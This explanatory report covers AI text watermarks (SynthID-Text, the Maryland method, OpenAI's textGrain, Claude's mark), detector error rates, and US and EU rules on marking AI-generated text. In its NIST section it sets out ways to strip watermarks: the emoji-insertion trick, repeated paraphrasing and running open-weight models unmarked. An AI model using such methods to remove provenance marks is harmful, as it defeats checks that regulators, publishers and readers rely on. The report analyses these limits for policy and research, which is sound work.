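Dathathri and colleagues compared the distortionary version of SynthID-Text with the Maryland soft rule on 200-token texts from Gemma 7B. The distortionary version had substantially higher detection rates for the same effect on text quality. Both methods used the same four-token hash, which makes the comparison fair. But Gemini uses the non-distortionary version, so the result does not show that Gemini's watermark is easier to detect than a Maryland one.

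Google then tested the gentler version in Gemini by sending a random share of queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the marked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The 20 million figure counts responses rather than ratings, and a thumbs-up is a crude measure of quality. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

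The watermark also adds little delay. With 30 rounds, Gemma 7B took 15.615 milliseconds per token instead of 15.527, an increase of 0.57%. Gumbel sampling added 0.26% and the Maryland rule 0.28%. The extra work stays the same as models grow, so the percentage increase is smaller for larger models.

Chatbot companies often complicate watermarking by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Dathathri and colleagues give two ways to watermark text in this setup. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the chatbot down, while the other maintains the chatbot's speed but may weaken the watermark.

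### From Gemini to Claude and ChatGPT

Google was watermarking Gemini's responses by October 2024, but OpenAI, where the idea had started, was still not watermarking ChatGPT's. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reported that the company worried about harming people who used its models for benign purposes, including non-English speakers. But Aaronson writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that OpenAI's leaders mostly feared that customers would dislike the watermark and move to a competitor without one.

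That fear is much weaker if competitors have to mark their text too, as the EU AI Act now requires. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. It applied the mark worldwide because it did not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. Raschka, who writes explanations of AI techniques, asked why the mark had to be worldwide, since it needs no retraining and a company could switch it on only for EU users. A reader replied that the Act may also cover output that ends up in the EU.

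OpenAI did choose a regional limit. On 5 October 2026, it announced its own watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Over the following weeks, eligible ChatGPT users in the EU would get it, as would users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Businesses using OpenAI's API can turn it on for selected models anywhere in the world. A month later, Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

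At the beginning of December 2026 the position was this:

| Product | Text that carries the mark | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Responses in the chatbot, since 2024 | Google restricts access; no public check for pasted text |
| Claude | Output of all listed models, worldwide, including through cloud partners | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Eligible users in the EU, in a rollout announced in October | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
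| OpenAI's API | Selected models, if the customer switches the mark on | The same approved groups |

The entry on pasted text comes from a guide by the editing company Vappingo, which found that Google's public checker accepts only images, video and audio. For Claude, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the groups that can apply, including regulators, the police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Some businesses that must check their own output can also apply.

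An ordinary reader therefore still has no way to check a suspicious text. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because the tool might miss marks or give false positives. Restricting access also makes forgery harder.

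### The dispute over quality

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, responded angrily to Anthropic's announcement. He argued that only the user's needs should affect the text a model writes for them. In a follow-up, which a reader quotes under Aaronson's post, Gruber accepted that the mark might change only the source of randomness, but thought it "highly unlikely" that this left the meaning unchanged. If the meaning were unchanged, he wrote, the mark's supporters would show examples.

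Aaronson replied that before the draw there is only "a cloud of probabilities", so there is no original text for the mark to spoil. An ordinary random number would also have picked one of many possible answers. Another reader suggested that the misunderstanding came from an explanation Gruber had linked to, which demonstrated a Maryland-style mark that does change the probabilities.

Gruber's criticism is fair for marks of that kind, which lowered scores in several tests. For Claude's mark, the evidence is mostly against him. The mathematics rules out an average loss of quality in single responses, Google found no loss in two tests with people, and Anthropic reports no effect in its own testing but gives no figures. Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* bases the claim in its title on an informal test.

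Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reports research in which watermarking changed a model's behaviour and made it less secure. A guarantee averaged over keys doesn't rule this out, because one fixed key could favour the first word of a harmful answer over the first word of a refusal. Gruber's other objection is that the mark is there for other readers rather than the person who asked for the text. Quality tests can't settle whether that is acceptable.

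### How often the detector is wrong

OpenAI has published detection rates for textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages with 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those with 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where there is less choice of words. OpenAI also states that textGrain matched or beat the other watermarks it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison.

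Whether a watermark survives editing depends on the length of the passage and on which words change, so the 17% in Rijo's title is not a general rate for edited text. A steep fall is still plausible, because in the set-up of the *Nature* paper each score depends on the scored token and the four before it. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, all five are intact at only 0.75^5, or about 24%, of positions. Independent tests of SynthID-Text also found that survival varied widely with the kind of edit.

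Even for unedited text, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can be wrong about far more than 1% of the passages it flags. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which 500 are watermarked and 9,500 were written by people. The detector flags 80% of the watermarked passages (400) and 1% of the human ones (95), so 95 of its 495 flags, or 19%, are wrong. If people had edited the watermarked passages so that the detector found only 17% of them, it would flag 85 of those and the same 95 human ones, and more than half of its flags would be wrong.

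A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more marked text. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of equal width, setting the false positive rate at 0.1% would lower detection from 80% to about 53%. The publisher would then find about 265 of the 500 marked passages and wrongly flag about 10 human ones, so fewer than 4% of the flags would be wrong.

A correct detection can also mislead, because it shows only that the model chose many of the words. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers could add an AI signature to their own drafts by using Claude to tidy up, translate or format them. Anthropic says a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, whereas a translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word. The mark does not identify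 the user.

A negative result is even weaker evidence. Detectors can miss short or edited passages, and Anthropic lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control the random draw. Each company's detector also checks only for that company's key, so Claude's detector cannot recognise text from ChatGPT.

### Models that anyone can run

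All the marks described here are added while the program draws tokens and aren't stored in the model's weights, the file of numbers that people download. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can therefore leave the mark out, while people using a model on a company's servers can do so only if the company lets them. Dathathri and colleagues name this as a limitation of SynthID-Text, because nobody can easily enforce marking on models that many separate people run.

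Watermarks are also hard to check when several companies offer the same open model and each marks its output with its own key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies doing this with a model such as DeepSeek. A reader who wanted to check a social media post would have to try a hundred detectors. A shared service could send the text to all of them, but the false positives would add up. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, independently of the others, 63% of human texts would trigger at least one of the hundred.

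## What the voluntary commitments and laws asked for

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all mark text now, but of the American and European rules in the table below, only the EU AI Act requires them to. The 2023 White House commitments and California's law cover images, video and audio, but not text. Executive Order 14110 mentioned text, but it assigned the work to federal agencies.

| Document | Does it cover text? | Who must act | From when | Penalty |
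|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | 15 companies that volunteered | Once a company has a marking system | None set |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Yes, in its definitions | Federal agencies | In steps from 2024; revoked in January 2025 | None for companies that don't mark |
| EU AI Act, hidden mark | Yes | Companies that provide AI systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Up to 3% of global turnover |
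| EU AI Act, visible label | Some published text | Organisations that use AI systems | 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of global turnover |
| EU Code of Practice, 2026 | Yes, above 200 tokens | Organisations that sign it | As in the Act; linked detectors by 2 February 2027 | None of its own |
| California's law | No | Services with over a million monthly users | August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |

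### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House, which are listed in its document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The fifth is to develop "provenance and/or watermarking systems for audio or visual content" and does not mention text.

Some news reports suggested that the promise also covered text. The German broadcaster DW reported in *AI* (2023) that the watermarks would cover "text, images, audio and videos", although the same article quotes an official as saying that the promise "applies to audio and visual content". The White House may have caused some of the confusion. Its fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions only letting users know when "content is AI generated". Someone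 who read the fact sheet but not the full commitments could easily have assumed that this included chatbot answers.

Even for images and sound, the promise was narrow. It applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. It set no deadline, and it covered only systems introduced after a company had developed its marking method, so a company that never finished one would have no mark to apply. It exempted the default voices of AI assistants and content that people could easily tell from reality. The mark had to identify the service or model but not the user. The companies also promised tools for checking whether content came from their own systems.

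Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also limits the promise to audio and visual content. The main difference is that the July text covers models stronger than the best in the industry, while the September text covers models stronger than the company's own best. A smaller company's next model could therefore be covered even if it was weaker than GPT-4.

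Neither version includes a penalty. KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reports that the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, acknowledged that the agreements did not define any recourse against a company that broke them, but said the government would use "every lever" it had. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's practice of acting against companies that break promises to consumers. That would not have helped with text, because the companies had made no promises about it.

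### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order defines watermarking as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove" in an AI system's output, to verify where the output came from or how it has changed. The definition lists "photos, videos, audio clips, or text", and the order's definition of synthetic content also includes text.

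No company had to watermark anything as a result. The order did put duties on companies that trained the largest models, but these were to report on their training plans, security and safety tests. The part on synthetic content, section 4.5, gave tasks to the government itself:

1. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department had to report on ways to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content.
2. Within another 180 days, it had to develop guidance on the existing tools.
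3. Within 180 days of that guidance, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, had to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content.
4. The council that writes federal purchasing rules had to consider changing them to take the guidance into account.

The instructions to agencies would have been due in June 2025 if every office had used all the time allowed, but President Trump revoked the order in January of that year.

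### What the government's report concluded about text

The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published its report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, in November 2024. The report covers nearly the same topics as section 4.5. It calls text "significantly more difficult to watermark" than images or sound because a text has less room for a hidden signal, small changes affect its meaning more, and people can easily edit it in ways that weaken the mark.

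The report also describes a simple way to remove many text watermarks without a second model. A user asks the chatbot to put an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis. The basic Maryland method chooses each word's green list from the token before it, which in this case is an emoji. Once the emojis are gone, the detector rebuilds the lists from the previous words instead. These lists are different, so the share of green tokens falls to about what chance would give.

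The report states that repeated paraphrasing can cut the detection rate to 20% for texts of about 225 words, but that ordinary paraphrasing only slightly reduces it for texts longer than about 400 words. The finding on longer texts comes from the Maryland group's 2023 tests. Later tests, mostly on shorter texts, gave widely varying results, so length alone is a poor predictor of whether a watermark can be detected after paraphrasing.

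NIST does not recommend a particular watermark and concludes that none of the techniques it reviewed is a complete solution. The report remained a technical reference after the order ended, but it was never binding. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the United States still has no general federal requirement to disclose that ordinary content came from an AI system.

### The duty to mark text in the EU

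Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains two duties, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls "marking" and "disclosure". Marking means embedding a signal that software can detect, and disclosure means giving a notice that people can see. The marking duty, in Article 50(2), covers text as well as images, audio and video.

The duty falls on providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. Anthropic is the provider of Claude. According to Barnes & Thornburg, a bank that builds a chatbot on Anthropic's model and offers it under the bank's brand may be the provider of that chatbot, and so may have the duty too.

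Providers must mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists the four standards that the marking method has to meet: it must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The Commission also paid for a study of how existing methods for text measure up. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, turns the four words into things a tester could check:

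- **Effective:** the method can tell AI-generated texts from human ones.
- **Robust:** the mark survives editing.
- **Reliable:** the method works consistently across different kinds of text, and the mark is hard to forge.
- **Interoperable:** one way of checking works for text from any provider.

These definitions are Puccetti's, not the law's. The Act requires the four standards only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. A watermark that paraphrasing often removes could therefore still comply if no feasible method did better. The authorities will have to decide how much loss of the watermark is acceptable.

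The duty to mark generated text began on 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market before that date, a later EU law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December to comply. Both dates have passed. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover.

Providers don't have to mark the output when a system only assists with standard editing. The Commission's example is grammar correction, according to *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (Stan, 2026). The boundary is unclear, and Puccetti points out that the Act does not define assistive use. Correcting a comma is probably exempt and writing an essay from a one-line prompt is not, but people often ask a chatbot for something in between, such as making a clumsy paragraph read better.

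Stan criticises Anthropic for marking proofread text anyway, and explains that a watermark applied while the model writes can't be limited to full drafts and left off corrected commas. Anthropic is free to mark proofread text because the exemption only removes the duty to do so. A positive result therefore can't show whether the law required the mark. The practical effect on a lightly corrected email is also smaller than Stan's title suggests, because a light proofread may leave too little of the mark to detect.

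### The narrower duty to show a label

Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, are responsible for the visible label. For text, Article 50(4) requires a label only if the text is published, informs the public and concerns a matter of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg's list of such matters includes politics, public services, justice, public health, consumer safety, the environment and economic or scientific developments open to public debate. A novel or an ordinary advertisement written by AI needs no label.

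Even a text on one of these subjects needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Checking only the grammar does not count as review. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written report on a hospital without a label if an editor has properly examined it, but the chatbot's provider must still mark the text.

The Commission has said that a hidden watermark doesn't replace the label on deepfakes, and Barnes & Thornburg expect the same to apply to text. This makes sense because a reader without access to a detector learns nothing from a watermark. The deployers' duty to label also began on 2 August 2026, with no extra time for older systems.

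### The Code of Practice

Because Article 50 is so general, the European Commission had six independent experts draft a code with more specific measures. The Commission's explanatory page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the Code as voluntary and as adding no obligations to the Act. Companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply, while others must prove to market surveillance authorities, which will assess each case, that their own measures are adequate.

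Text was a problem for the drafters from the start. The first draft of the European Commission's transparency code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), still asked for advice on how to mark software code and very short texts. The final version came out on 10 June 2026. It generally expects at least two layers of marking, because no single technique meets all four standards, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The trade news site PPC Land identifies the layers as signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Both apply to images, audio and video, and to text in files that have room for metadata, such as a PDF.

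Free-form text, such as a chatbot answer that a user can copy and paste, needs only one layer because it can't carry metadata. Providers must watermark it if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many emails, product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that, so the Code doesn't require providers to watermark them.

The 200-token threshold is a reasonable compromise, but detection isn't yet dependable at that length. PPC Land notes that the Code allows lower reliability for texts just above 200 tokens, and OpenAI's detection figures also show this. The Code also makes logging optional, although retrieval depends on it.

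**Who can use the detectors.** Signatories must offer a way to check whether content came from their systems, and it must in principle be free. Freshfields mentions one exception, for providers with fewer than a million monthly users. If the detector is expensive to run, they may charge a fair fee to someone who makes an unreasonable number of requests. Regulators, the police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free access without limits on volume.

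Accounts differ on what access everyone else will have. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, describes a system that lets the public check content. The law firm PLMJ adds that only specialists will have access to less reliable mechanisms, such as watermark detection in free-form text. Both can be true if the public can check images while only approved groups can check pasted text, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged it so far.

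By 2 February 2027, providers must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this in one of four ways:

- a standard interface that sends a query to the right detector;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories;
- another solution that works about as well.

NIST observed that most text watermarks carry no information beyond their own presence, so the signpost looks hardest to apply to text. An interface that sends a text to every provider's detector would work, but each detector would add its own false positives.

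About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission's list (2026) had grown to 266 by 18 November. Only 103 of them had signed the section on marking, and some of those sell marking tools or are not AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on that list, but xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not. Those four still have to obey Article 50 for any system they provide in the EU.

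A signature is also a poor guide to how soon a company will mark text. OpenAI backed the Code in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), the day after the Code was published. That document described marks for images but none for text, and OpenAI announced its text watermark almost four months later.

### How the Code compares with the Commission's study

Puccetti finished the manuscript in January 2026, between the first and final drafts of the Code, and the Commission published it in May. He divides the available methods into five groups, including watermarks, metadata and logging, and finds that none meets all the requirements. The main difficulty is a conflict between robustness and reliability. A mark that survives heavy editing is open to forgery, while one that breaks with any change, such as a digital signature, is hard to forge but easy to remove.

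For general-purpose chatbots, Puccetti suggests combining watermarks and metadata, which is close to the Code's two layers. But he explains that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can delete the signed metadata and then alter the watermarked text. For free-form text, the Code relies on the watermark alone, so a reader can't treat a missing signature as a warning.

The study and the Code also take similar approaches to detectors. Puccetti proposes a central service that would check for valid metadata first and, if it found none, send the text to every participating provider. The Code's standard interface would serve much the same purpose. The Commission lists expert studies among the material the drafters considered, but this doesn't show where any particular measure came from.

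Puccetti concludes that current techniques are "effective, robust and reliable", with a few weaknesses. That is too generous for plain text, because he also finds that no method meets every requirement, and paraphrasing removed a large share of the watermarks in several tests. His more cautious recommendations are easier to defend. For sensitive documents such as AI-written medical reports, for instance, he suggests metadata, which a hospital can keep attached to the file.

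### California's law as a contrast

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50. It applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users or visitors worldwide. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it covers images, video and audio but not text, so it can't be the reason for Claude's text watermark. The penalty is $5,000 per violation for each day it continues. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is small compared with 3% of a large AI company's global turnover.

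### How far the Maryland research shaped these texts

The clearest link to the Maryland research is in NIST's report. The report cites *A Watermark for Large Language Models* as its example of a red and green list and as evidence that low-entropy text is hard to mark. It also cites the group's follow-up paper on paraphrasing. NIST used the research as much to explain the limits of text watermarks as to show that they could work.

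There is no such evidence for the other American documents. The White House commitments appeared six months after the first Maryland paper, but they cite no research on watermarking and leave text out. The order's definition of watermarking and its section on synthetic content mention text but cite no method. Puccetti writes that research on marking AI-generated text largely began in 2023, the year of the Maryland paper, but the timing does not show that the paper influenced Europe's Article 50 or the Code. The Code requires companies to watermark free-form text but lets them use methods other than Maryland's, and Anthropic met the requirement with a version of Google's.
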